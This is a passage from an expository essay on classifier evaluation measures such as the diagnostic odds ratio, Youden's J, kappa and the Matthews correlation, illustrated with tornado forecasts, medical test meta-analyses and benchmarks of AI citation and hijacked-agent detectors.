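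The data are too sparse for that. The three intervals overlap almost entirely, and MRI's extends to 340 because MRI missed only two of the 41 patients with metastases. If it had missed one more, its DOR would have been 50, slightly below CT's, while its J would have fallen only from 0.75 to 0.73. The DOR divides by the number of misses, so when there are only two or three, a single patient can change it by a third.

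Their conclusion about other metastases is no firmer. They say ultrasound does better in the liver and the lymph nodes. In the liver it has a DOR of 54, against 17 for CT and 15 for MRI. But only five to seven patients per scan had liver metastases, and the interval for ultrasound runs from 9.9 to 299. In the lymph nodes, CT has a slightly higher DOR than ultrasound, at 6.1 against 6.0.

Suzuki compares two tests by dividing one DOR by the other, which gives a relative odds ratio. If different people took the two tests, the variance of the log relative odds ratio is the sum of the variances of the two log DORs. For the two AI judges, A's DOR is 18.6 and B's is 16.0, so the relative odds ratio is 1.16. Treating the judges as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.56 to 2.41, so we can't tell from this test set which judge has the higher DOR.

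Suzuki gives a separate method for tests that classify the same cases, as the two judges did. Among the cases that are actually positive, it divides the number that only the first test flagged by the number that only the second flagged. It does the same among the actual negatives, then divides the first result by the second. The method uses only the cases on which the tests disagree, and those counts are missing for the judges. Suzuki also warns that two accurate tests seldom disagree, so the interval can be very wide.

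### Equal odds ratios, unequal classifiers

The biggest problem with the DOR is that very different classifiers can have the same value.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.997 | 37 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 36 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 36 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 81 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 81 | 0.80 |

Among 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people, the test in the top row finds 100 of the ill and wrongly flags 3 of the healthy. The test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 finds 900 and wrongly flags 200. Their DORs are nearly equal, but few doctors would regard the tests as interchangeable. Suzuki, who gives the pair with a DOR of 81, attributes the problem to the use of odds, which can exaggerate very small differences. Reducing an error rate from 1% to 0.1% barely changes J but multiplies the DOR by about ten.

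The effect can reverse a sensible ranking of tests. In training slides from Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, a test with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a DOR of 99. A test with 90% for both has a DOR of only 81.

Finley's case shows why a classifier that rarely predicts the positive class can keep a high DOR. Withdrawing half his warnings at random would have halved J but lowered his DOR only from 45.3 to 28.5. Continuing to withdraw warnings at random would have brought J toward zero, but the DOR would never have dropped below his positive likelihood ratio of 21. When sensitivity and the false positive rate are both tiny, their odds are almost the same as the rates, so the DOR is almost the same as the positive likelihood ratio, which random withdrawal doesn't change.

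A forecaster with Finley's DOR could also have been further along his curve in the other direction, with a sensitivity and specificity of 87% each. On his data, that forecaster would have caught 44 of the 51 tornadoes instead of 28, but raised 356 false alarms instead of 72. Anyone deciding whether to adopt the forecasts would want to know which of these two forecasters they were getting.

Glas and colleagues accept this objection. They recommend the DOR where the balance between misses and false alarms "is not of immediate importance", and otherwise advise using sensitivity and specificity. This is a large concession for rare classes, where the main question is usually how many false alarms people will accept for each extra positive found.

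### Large in epidemiology, small in diagnosis

Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, object to judging diagnostic tests by the standard epidemiologists use for risk factors. Epidemiologists regard an odds ratio of 3 as strong. Estrogen replacement therapy, taken without other hormones, has roughly that odds ratio as a risk factor for cancer of the womb lining. But a test with a DOR of 3 is very poor. If it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, it finds only 25% of the ill. If it finds 80% of the ill, it wrongly flags 57% of the healthy. To find 80% while wrongly flagging 10%, a test would need a DOR of 36.

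Continuous measurements do little better. Pepe and colleagues consider a blood marker that is normally distributed in both groups, and they calculate its odds ratio for a step from the 16th to the 84th percentile of healthy people. Even if that odds ratio is 16, a threshold that flags 10% of the healthy misses more than 40% of the ill.

They also give an example with real patients, using two blood markers associated with pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. In a logistic regression that already includes CA-19-9, CA-125 has a statistically significant odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002). But at a false positive rate of 5%, adding CA-125 to CA-19-9 only raises the share of cancers detected from 68% to 71%. A researcher who looked only at the odds ratio would expect a much larger improvement.

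The same gap can hide a difference between groups of patients. Pepe and colleagues imagine a marker that finds 97% of ill men and wrongly flags 6% of healthy men, while for women the figures are 94% and 3%. The odds ratio is 506.6 for both sexes, so a regression that checks whether the marker works differently in men and women would find no difference. But among 900 healthy people of each sex, the marker would wrongly flag 54 men and 27 women. Pepe and colleagues consider the marker a better screening test for women than for men, because a program for healthy people has to keep false alarms very low.

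Part of this criticism is about how to interpret the scale, and a reader who knows that a decent test needs a DOR of 30 or more won't be impressed by a DOR of 3. That knowledge doesn't help with the sexes example, where the DOR is enormous and identical in both groups. Pepe and colleagues still see a use for the odds ratio in public health, because a factor that triples the risk can identify a group worth screening, even if it is useless for predicting which members of the group will fall ill.

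### When a cell is empty

"Never tornado" has no hits and no false alarms, so its DOR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, while balanced accuracy and kappa both give it the score for having no skill. A classifier with at least one hit and no false alarms has an infinite DOR, however many positives it misses. Ranked by DOR, the judge in Collot and colleagues' example that found 20% of violations and wrongly flagged nothing would beat every judge with at least one miss and one false alarm.

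The usual remedy, which Glas and colleagues mention, is to add 0.5 to all four counts. For tornado forecasts it produces an absurd result:

| Forecaster | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct "no" | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley, plus 0.5 | 28.5 | 72.5 | 23.5 | 2,680.5 | 44.8 |
| Never tornado, plus 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51.5 | 2,752.5 | 53.4 |

A forecaster who never issues a warning again scores higher than Finley, as on accuracy. The standard error of this forecaster's log odds ratio is about 2, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.05 to about 2,700. Because that interval excludes 1, a careless analyst could report that the forecaster was significantly better than chance.

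Adding 0.5 to every cell in effect invents a warning that counts as half a hit and half a false alarm. Tornadoes struck in only 1.8% of forecast periods, so a warning with a 50% chance of success is very good. It determines the result because there are no real warnings to outweigh it. A fairer correction would split the invented warning in proportion to how often tornadoes occur, into 0.018 of a hit and 0.982 of a false alarm. "Never tornado" then has a DOR of exactly 1.

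The correction does less harm when the classes are similar in size, because half a hit and half a false alarm are then close to what chance would produce. When one class is rare, reporting the DOR as undefined is safer.

### Combining studies

The DOR has been most useful in meta-analysis, where researchers combine many studies of the same test. Different studies often set different thresholds, and averaging their sensitivities and specificities separately can then make the test look worse than it is. Suppose one laboratory uses a strict threshold and gets a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.997, while another uses a lenient one and gets 0.90 and 0.80. Both have a DOR of about 36, but the averages, 0.50 and 0.90, correspond to a DOR of only about 9.

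In 1993, Moses and Littenberg published a way to combine studies that use different thresholds. For each study they calculated the log DOR, which is the log odds of a positive result among the ill minus the log odds among the healthy. They also calculated the sum of these two log odds, which measures how readily the study's threshold gives a positive result. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the log DOR from this sum. If the line is flat, the DOR doesn't depend on the threshold, and e raised to the power of the line's intercept is a summary DOR for all the studies.

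Glas and colleagues demonstrate the method on two kinds of magnetic resonance scan for blocked arteries. The summary DOR was 62 for the older technique and 376 for one that uses gadolinium as a contrast agent. Neither line was flat, so they couldn't compare the two directly. Instead, they put all the studies into one regression, with variables for the kind of scan and how the radiologists processed the images. After adjustment, the DOR with gadolinium was 7.5 times as high, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 22. Adjusting sensitivity and specificity as a pair in the same way is much harder, which explains much of the DOR's appeal in this field.

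Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues (2013), in *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, report that researchers increasingly replace the method with hierarchical models, which Cochrane recommends for its own reviews. These models properly account for sampling error within each study and unexplained differences between studies. The best known, the bivariate model, treats the log odds of sensitivity and of specificity as varying together from study to study. It suits studies that share a threshold and produces a summary sensitivity and specificity. An equivalent model, by Rutter and Gatsonis, produces a summary ROC curve and suits studies whose thresholds differ.

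The current edition of Cochrane's *Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2023) comes with worked code in *Code for undertaking meta-analysis* (Takwoingi, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2023). The code first fits the bivariate model, then calculates the DOR by adding the average log odds of sensitivity and specificity and exponentiating the sum. In the example, 37 studies of the anti-CCP antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis give a summary sensitivity of 66%, a specificity of 96% and a DOR of 43. Patrick Bossuyt, who with Glas proposed the DOR as a single indicator of test performance in 2003, is one of the handbook's two senior editors.

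A workshop handout by Takwoingi, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy studies*, combines 65 studies of a rapid malaria test. Its worked result gives 95% for both sensitivity and specificity but omits the DOR, which would be about 356. A clinic could learn much less from the DOR than from those percentages about how many cases it will miss.

Some reviewers still use the DOR as their main measure. Tykocki and Rakasz (2026), in *Intraoperative Spectroscopic and Mass Spectrometric Assessment of Glioma Margins*, combine 24 studies, with 1,784 patients, of devices that help surgeons distinguish brain tumor from healthy tissue during an operation. They cite the Cochrane handbook, but they pool the DOR directly, with a standard method that weights each study by its precision and allows for differences between studies. The pooled DOR is 65.7, with a 95% interval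 of 42.3 to 102.4. *Diagnostic imaging modalities in Dyspnoea and suspected acute heart failure* instead follows the handbook's approach. Its primary outcomes are sensitivity and specificity from a bivariate model, and the DOR is one of several figures derived from that model.

Pooling DORs directly is defensible if they are similar across studies, and Glas and colleagues allow it in that case. But Tykocki and Rakasz misinterpret the result when they write that the devices were about 66 times more likely to give a positive result in tumor than in normal brain. Their pooled sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.88 imply that a positive result was about 7 times as likely. They also call any DOR above 50 "excellent", but a device with a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 99.8% would also qualify, even though it would miss nine tumor samples in ten.

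At least one of their pooled values can't be right. They report a pooled DOR of 18.4 for optical coherence tomography, one of the three technologies, in distinguishing tumor from normal tissue. But the six results they list for that technology, covering all its uses, have DORs between 22.3 and 66.3, and a weighted average can't be lower than every value that goes into it.

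## Should a score depend on how common the positive class is?

Reviewers can combine studies using the DOR because it doesn't change when an illness becomes more common, as long as the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The same is true of J, but not of accuracy, kappa or PPV. Suzuki considers one test, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, in populations where 1%, 50% and 99% of people are ill. The 10% row and the J and PPV columns below are calculated from the same sensitivity and specificity.

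| Prevalence | J | DOR | Accuracy | Kappa | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 36 | 80.1% | 0.065 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 36 | 81.0% | 0.40 | 33.3% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 36 | 85.0% | 0.70 | 81.8% |
| 99% | 0.70 | 36 | 89.9% | 0.12 | 99.8% |

In the last row, healthy people are the rare class. Almost all positive results are correct, but about 93% of negative results are wrong, so kappa is low again.

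Baygin and colleagues sorted 22 measures by whether their values change when only prevalence changes. Eleven do not, including balanced accuracy, J, the likelihood ratios and the DOR. The other eleven do, including both predictive values, the F1 score, kappa and the Matthews correlation. Baygin and colleagues don't rank the two groups, and which group people prefer will depend on what they want from a score.

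Someone comparing classifiers across test sets wants a score that doesn't change just because the share of positives does. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested 13 tools for detecting citations made up by language models. In one of their test sets, 54.2% of the citations are fabricated, and in another, 62.5% are. They compare the tools on sensitivity and the false positive rate, since a tool's PPV or F1 score could rise from the first set to the second merely because the second has a higher proportion of fabrications.

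A journal editor considering such a tool instead wants to know how many of the citations it flags in actual submissions will turn out to be fabricated. The editor can't work that out from any measure that leaves out prevalence.

### Vach's defence of kappa

The statistician Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. Vach and Gerke (2023) give the reasoning in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If two raters each call half of the cases positive, they could disagree on every case. If each calls 15% positive, they can disagree on at most 30% of the cases, so they must agree on at least 70%.

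Chance agreement rises in the same way, from 50% if each rater calls half of the cases positive to 82% if each calls 90% positive. An agreement rate of 80% is therefore respectable for raters who call half of the cases positive, and gives a kappa of 0.60. For raters who call 90% positive, 80% is the lowest agreement rate possible, and kappa is −0.11, while Gwet's AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke conclude that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems and that no sensible measure of agreement can ignore prevalence.

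An example from animal eye examinations supports them. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners judged whether animals were fit for breeding and agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, with 52 joint yeses and one joint no. Kappa was 0.18. When the paper rebalances the table to 27 joint yeses and 26 joint noes, kappa rises to 0.77, though the number of agreements is the same. But the examiners in the second table are better at agreeing on which eyes to reject. They agree on 26 of the 33 eyes that at least one of them rejected, compared with one of eight in the first table.

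Vach and Gerke hold the agreement rate fixed while prevalence changes. Suzuki holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, so Vach and Gerke's argument doesn't yet answer the complaint that kappa falls although the test is the same. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, has a simple model that connects the two, in which each observer is right with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90% for both observers and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases whatever the prevalence, but kappa is 0.64 when half of the cases are positive and 0.07 when 1% are.

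The observers are equally skilled in both populations, but their labels are less reliable in the second. When one observer says yes, the other also says yes 82% of the time if half of the cases are positive, but only 17% of the time if 1% are positive, because most yeses are then mistakes. So the fall in kappa reflects a real loss for anyone who relies on the labels.

Epidemiologists notice the loss when they use an imperfect test to look for the causes of a disease. In 1988 *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* related kappa to how far measurement errors pull an odds ratio towards 1. Suppose an exposure triples the odds of a disease, and researchers detect the exposure with Suzuki's test. If half of the healthy people were exposed, the researchers will find an odds ratio of about 2.2. If 1% were exposed, they will find about 1.08 and probably miss the effect. J is 0.70 in both studies,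 while kappa is 0.70 in the first and 0.065 in the second.

Suzuki also objects that swapping a test's sensitivity and specificity changes kappa. At a prevalence of 1%, Suzuki's first test, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, has a kappa of 0.065. A second test with those values swapped has a kappa of 0.12, although J and the DOR are the same for both. This is hard to count against kappa, because a clinic that has to follow up every positive result would see a large difference between the tests. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, the first test finds 90 of the ill and wrongly flags 1,980 healthy people, while the second finds 80 and wrongly flags 990.

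The defence justifies using kappa to describe how a test or a pair of raters performs in one population. It doesn't justify comparing a kappa from a hospital with one from a screening program, and Vach and Gerke don't claim that it does.

### One positive in ten thousand

The case for including prevalence is clearest with a very good classifier and a very rare target. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99 and one case in 10,000 is positive, balanced accuracy is 0.99, J is 0.98 and the DOR is 9,801. In a million cases, the classifier finds 99 of the 100 positives but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 negatives. Its PPV is therefore just under 1% (99 of 10,098 flags), and kappa is 0.019.

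Reading the balanced accuracy of 0.99 as the share of flags that are correct would overstate that share by a factor of a hundred. The classifier can still be useful, even though its PPV is 1% and its kappa is hardly better than that of guessing. It cuts the cases that need attention from a million to about 10,000 and misses only one positive. A second test of the same quality, if its errors were independent of the first's, would reduce the flags to about 98 true positives and 100 false ones.

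Kappa also has a weakness at this prevalence, because it can stay almost the same when a classifier misses far more positives. If the classifier discarded half of its flags at random, it would find about 50 of the 100 positives instead of 99. J would fall from 0.98 to 0.49, but kappa would only fall from 0.0192 to 0.0190. Kappa is J multiplied by a factor, and when nearly every flag is false, halving the flags almost doubles that factor. PPV wouldn't change at all, so a developer who relied on either kappa or PPV could lose half of the positives without noticing.

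### Sensitivity and specificity also move

The appeal of J and the DOR depends on a test keeping the same sensitivity and specificity in a new population. Leeflang and colleagues checked this in 23 meta-analyses of medical tests by modelling how both rates varied with prevalence. They found, as reported in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), that specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, while sensitivity followed no clear pattern. Some of the changes reached 40 percentage points.

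Murad and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in 92 Cochrane reviews. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups, from lowest to highest prevalence. Compared with the first group, the odds that an ill person would test positive were 1.17, 1.32 and 1.47 times as high in the second, third and fourth groups. The odds that a healthy person would test negative were 0.74, 0.65 and 0.47 times as high.

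The change from the lowest group to the highest would raise the sensitivity of Suzuki's test from 0.90 to 0.93 and lower its specificity from 0.80 to 0.65. J would fall from 0.70 to 0.58 and the DOR from 36 to 25. Both measures are less constant than the algebra suggests, but they vary far less than kappa or PPV does between a rare illness and a common one.

Changing the number of ill people can't by itself change how a test works on each of them, so if sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, something else must vary too. In *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig distinguish real reasons for this variation from artefactual ones, which come from how researchers carried out the study.

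The main real reason is the mix of cases. Most illnesses come in degrees, and a test errs most often on people near the line between ill and healthy. Patients at a specialist clinic are there because another doctor was already worried, so more of them are ill, more of the ill are severely ill, and more of the healthy are borderline. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, and clears 98% of clearly healthy people and 80% of borderline ones. Here is how it would do with 1,000 people in each of two settings:

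| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10 | 300 |
| Mildly ill | 40 | 100 |
| Borderline | 50 | 300 |
| Clearly healthy | 900 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 86% |
| Specificity | 97% | 89% |
| J | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| DOR | 67 | 51 |

The test works the same way for each kind of person in both places, but its J is higher in the clinic and its DOR is higher in general practice. These two measures, which don't depend on prevalence, therefore lead to opposite conclusions about where the test works better.

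Sensitivity and specificity can appear to change with prevalence because the reference standard, the method researchers use to decide who is ill, is imperfect. Consider a test that never errs and a reference standard that misses 10% of the ill and labels 2% of the healthy as ill. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, the standard labels 288 as ill, and 198 of these are healthy. The test correctly classifies the 198 as healthy, but the researchers count them as misses and report a sensitivity of 31%. If half of the people were ill, the test's apparent sensitivity would be 98%, and its apparent specificity would fall from 99.9% to 91%. As prevalence rises, sensitivity also rises and specificity falls in the data of Murad and colleagues.

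In a case-control study, researchers recruit known patients and known healthy people separately. They therefore choose the proportion of ill people, and the cases are often clear-cut, which makes the test look better than it would in ordinary practice. Murad and colleagues excluded 571 such studies for this reason. They also found that only 14 of the 92 reviews discussed whether the severity of illness might affect accuracy, and only seven compared results at different prevalences.

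### Balanced test sets for rare targets

Developers of AI detectors usually build their test sets like case-control studies, collecting roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives, because a set with the natural proportion of positives would have to be enormous to measure sensitivity with any precision. However, PPV and kappa on the balanced set can be very different from their values in use.

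Two of the language models that Kim and colleagues tested as citation checkers have the same balanced accuracy. The first two rows below come from the benchmark, and the rest are calculated from them and the share of citations that are fabricated. Even 2% is probably higher than the share in accepted papers. An audit by the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and each paper cites many works.

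| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 47.6% |
| False positive rate | 41.1% | 5.0% |
| Kappa on the benchmark (54.2% fabricated) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| PPV on the benchmark | 71% | 92% |
| PPV if 2% are fabricated | 4.0% | 16% |
| Kappa if 2% are fabricated | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Among 1,000 citations, 20 of them fabricated, GPT-5.1 would find 17 and wrongly flag about 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro would find 10 and wrongly flag 49. The two models have the same balanced accuracy at any prevalence. GPT-5.1's kappa is slightly higher than Gemini's on the benchmark but much lower when 2% of citations are fabricated, so a kappa from a balanced test set doesn't show how well a model would do on the journal's submissions.

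PPV changes the most with prevalence, but the two classifiers stay in the same order. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of a positive before testing multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The classifier with the higher likelihood ratio therefore has the higher PPV at every prevalence. A benchmark can show which of two tools will have the larger share of correct flags, even when it can't show how large that share will be.

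This calculation assumes that the two benchmark rates stay fixed, but they can change too. On the second public test set, GPT-5.1's false positive rate was 6.9 points higher. Kim and colleagues also found that most of the language models wrongly flag many papers published after their training data ends, so a journal whose authors cite recent work can expect more false alarms.

The share of a machine-text detector's flags that are correct also depends on how common machine-written text is. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested several detectors on 1,530 human and 1,716 machine-written passages in Kazakh. One model that he had trained for the purpose caught every passage from the four generators in its training data and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the human passages. Among the human passages and those from the four generators, 92% of its flags were correct. If 5% of the texts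 a university receives were machine-written, and the model's error rates stayed the same, 41% of its flags would be correct.

The false positive rate of 7.6% is an average over different kinds of text. It was 4.2% for student reports and essays, 10.3% for general web pages and 24.4% for passages cut to their first 50 words. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, a rate of 24.4% would mean that no more than 18% of the flags on short answers were right. Two publicly available detectors did far worse, and Ozaman calculates that 93% and 97% of their flags would fall on honest writers under the same assumption.

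His own improved detector flags 0.9% of human passages and catches 85.2% of text from known generators, which gives a PPV of 83% at the same prevalence. But the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 2.7%, so the PPV could be anywhere from about 92% to 62%. The range is this wide because small changes in specificity have a large effect on PPV when positives are rare.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar drop for software that watches AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector has an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts would be right if 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, and 0.4% if one run in a thousand were. These figures fit a sensitivity of about 0.80 and a false positive rate of about 0.20, at which 80% of the alerts would be right on a balanced set.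 A second detector finds only 68% of the attacks, but 23.8% of its alerts would be right if 2% of runs were attacks. Its PPV is then about three times that of the first detector, although its J is only slightly higher, at about 0.64 against 0.60.

The paper emphasizes the kind of negatives in the test set as much as prevalence. Both detectors flag harmless runs more often when those runs were chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks. A PPV therefore means little unless the developer says which negatives were used to calculate it.

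How developers adjust a balanced set to a lower prevalence also matters. They can discard positives until only 2% are left, or keep them all and give each a smaller weight. An earlier version of the study discarded positives, and its interval for the first detector was 2.46 times as wide as the interval with weights.

Even a carefully set threshold may give different error rates on different data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its text detectors to flag 1% of the human text in benchmarks, but they flagged more than 1% in the web pages it used as a control, though its counting method overstates the excess. One detector's sensitivity to fully machine-written English also varied, at 0.899 or 0.725 depending on whether some of the test data was included.

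Some benchmarks now report PPV at an assumed prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot users with malicious aims, assumes 8%. At that prevalence, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 16 of every hundred requests, seven of them malicious and nine harmless. The true prevalence is seldom known, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting PPV over a plausible range of prevalences.

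It also suggests checking only where attacks are more common, for example before large money transfers. A defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest calls has a PPV of 8% if one call in a thousand is an attack and 48% if one in a hundred is. To reach a PPV of about 48% without moving the checks, its developers would have to cut wrongful interruptions from 1% to 0.1% of honest calls.

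## Which formal properties the measures have

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, tried to settle which measure to use by listing the properties a good one should have and proving which measures have them. Their list does not include independence from prevalence.

### The list

The property they consider most important is a constant baseline, meaning that all classifiers that guess at random should get the same average score, however often they predict the positive class. Balanced accuracy, J and kappa have this property, but accuracy does not. On Finley's data, a forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random would average 94.7% accuracy, and one who warned at random half of the time would average 50%.

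Monotonicity means that correcting an error, such as turning a miss into a hit, always raises the score. Strong monotonicity also requires that adding a correct answer to the record raises the score and adding an error lowers it.

A measure has class symmetry if its score stays the same when we call the other class positive. It has plain symmetry if its score stays the same when forecasts and outcomes swap places, which is true of kappa but not of J.

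Two more properties are that only a perfect classifier gets the best possible score and that only a classifier that is wrong every time gets the worst. Sensitivity lacks the first, since always warning gives 100%. Kappa lacks the second, because its lowest value depends on prevalence. A forecaster who was wrong on all of Finley's 2,803 occasions would have a kappa of −0.04, but it would be −1 if tornadoes had occurred on half of them.

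The last property is distance. A measure has this property if the gap between a score and the best possible score, treated as the distance between two sets of labels, obeys the triangle inequality. This means the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Accuracy has this property because its gap is the share of cases on which two sets of labels differ. So if the reference labels are wrong for 2% of cases, a classifier's measured accuracy is within two percentage points of its true accuracy.

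The table gives the results for two classes. Gösgens and colleagues did not examine the DOR, but its column follows from their definitions.

| Property | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy, J | Kappa | MCC | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | if no cell is empty |
| Strong monotonicity | yes | yes | no | yes | if no cell is empty |
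| Class symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry of forecasts and outcomes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Best score only if perfect | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Worst score only if always wrong | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Distance | yes | no | no | no | no |

The DOR loses several of these properties because of empty cells, which also leave random warnings without a finite average.

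### Why no measure has them all

Gösgens and colleagues proved that no two-class measure can have monotonicity, distance and a constant baseline together. Their proof uses just a record of n forecast periods with a single tornado. Let d₁ be the gap from a perfect score for a forecaster who issues one warning, in the wrong period. Let d₂ be the gap for a forecaster who issues two warnings, one of them in the right period, and d₃ the gap for one who issues two warnings, both in the wrong periods.

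A random forecaster with one warning is right with probability 1/n, and one with two warnings catches the tornado with probability 2/n. If both have the same average score, then

(n − 1)d₁ = 2d₂ + (n − 2)d₃.

Three sets of labels have a tornado in period 1 only, in period 2 only, and in both periods, respectively. The third set is d₂ away from each of the others, which are d₁ apart, so the triangle inequality gives d₁ ≤ 2d₂. Substituting this into the equation gives d₁ ≥ d₃. But the forecaster with two wrong warnings makes one more error than the forecaster with one, so monotonicity requires d₃ > d₁.

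Gösgens and colleagues keep monotonicity, because without it a higher score would no longer mean a better match. Dropping the distance requirement instead leaves a family of measures, including the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), that have all the other properties on the list. For two classes they recommend the MCC, partly because its arccosine is a proper distance with an approximately constant baseline. For more classes they prefer a new measure, symmetric balanced accuracy. With two classes, this is the mean of sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV, which is 0.70 for Finley's forecasts.

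A measure that is not a distance can fall sharply when the reference labels contain errors. If the test that never errs is checked against an imperfect standard among 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, its measured accuracy is still 97.9%, but its MCC is only 0.52. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns about this problem and attributes many misreadings of the MCC and other measures to imperfect reference standards and varying prevalence.

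### The case for the MCC

The biochemist B. W. Matthews introduced the coefficient in 1975 to judge predictions of protein structure. In terms of the four counts, this correlation between true and predicted labels is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Finley's MCC is 73,384/194,775, or 0.377. It is also the geometric mean of his J (0.523) and PPV + NPV − 1 (0.271). The MCC therefore reflects both how well he detected tornadoes and how far people could trust his forecasts.

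Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* that a high MCC guarantees high sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV, while a high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these four rates, since either PPV or NPV can still be very low. Chicco and Jurman have also argued for the MCC over kappa and the DOR in separate papers.

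Three of their constructed examples show how far the measures can diverge. The kappas and DORs below follow from their counts.

| Hits | Misses | False alarms | True negatives | J | MCC | Kappa | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 94,900 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1,898 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 81 |
| 90,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | infinite |

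In the top row only 2% of positive results are correct, and in the middle row only 0.1% of negative results are. Chicco and colleagues call J and balanced accuracy misleading in the middle row. That criticism is fair if the reader wants to know whether to believe a negative result, but the classifier correctly classifies 90% of each class, as J indicates. Chicco and colleagues also accept that in the top row it is far better than guessing, despite its MCC of 0.14.

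The bottom row shows how weak the guarantee becomes at moderate values. The square of the MCC is J multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1. Neither factor can exceed 1, so each factor, and therefore each of the four rates, is at least the square of the MCC. An MCC of 0.9 guarantees rates of at least 81%, but an MCC of 0.30 guarantees only 9%. The classifier in the bottom row is at that minimum, since it recognizes one negative in eleven.

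The guarantee is a good argument against the DOR, which is 1,898 in the top row even though nearly every positive result is wrong, but not against kappa. For a classifier that beats chance, kappa never exceeds the MCC, so a high kappa guarantees at least as much as an equally high MCC.

Chicco and colleagues also compared four classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. A decision tree had the highest MCC, 0.447, while naive Bayes had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.722. The choice of measure can therefore change which classifier ranks first, but this comparison doesn't establish which ranking is right. The four MCCs all lie between 0.408 and 0.447, and each test set held about a dozen people. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison leaves out sampling error.

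They concede that J is better than the MCC in three situations: when the prevalence in the test set differs from the real one, when the classifiers were tested on different data, and when the question is how close a classifier is to guessing. They illustrate the second with two hypothetical publications. Classifier A has a sensitivity and specificity of 70% on a balanced test set, which gives an MCC of 0.4. Classifier B has 80% for both on a set with 5% positives, which gives 0.3. Anyone choosing by the published MCCs would pick A, although B has the higher MCC whenever both are tested on the same data.

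To examine closeness to guessing, they use a version of Peirce's infallible forecaster in which students copy the correct answers to some questions on a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. J always equals the fraction copied, but the MCC can differ from it when the students' proportion of yes answers does not match the proportion among the correct answers.

These exceptions cover many studies, and would include most comparisons across publications and most balanced test sets for rare targets. Yet the advice to use the MCC has been repeated without them. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls the MCC robust to class imbalance. It warns that PPV, NPV, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence, but does not include the MCC in that warning.

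### Objections to the MCC

Ferrer objects that when two classifiers have the same J, the MCC is higher for the one whose answers are split less evenly between positive and negative. Suppose there are 100 positives and 100 negatives. One classifier finds 50 positives and flags no negatives. Another finds all 100 positives but also flags 50 negatives. Both make 50 errors and have an MCC of 0.58. If we toss a coin for each case to decide which classifier to use, we expect 75 hits and 25 false alarms, again 50 errors, but the MCC falls to 0.50. Accuracy, J and kappa are the same for all three.

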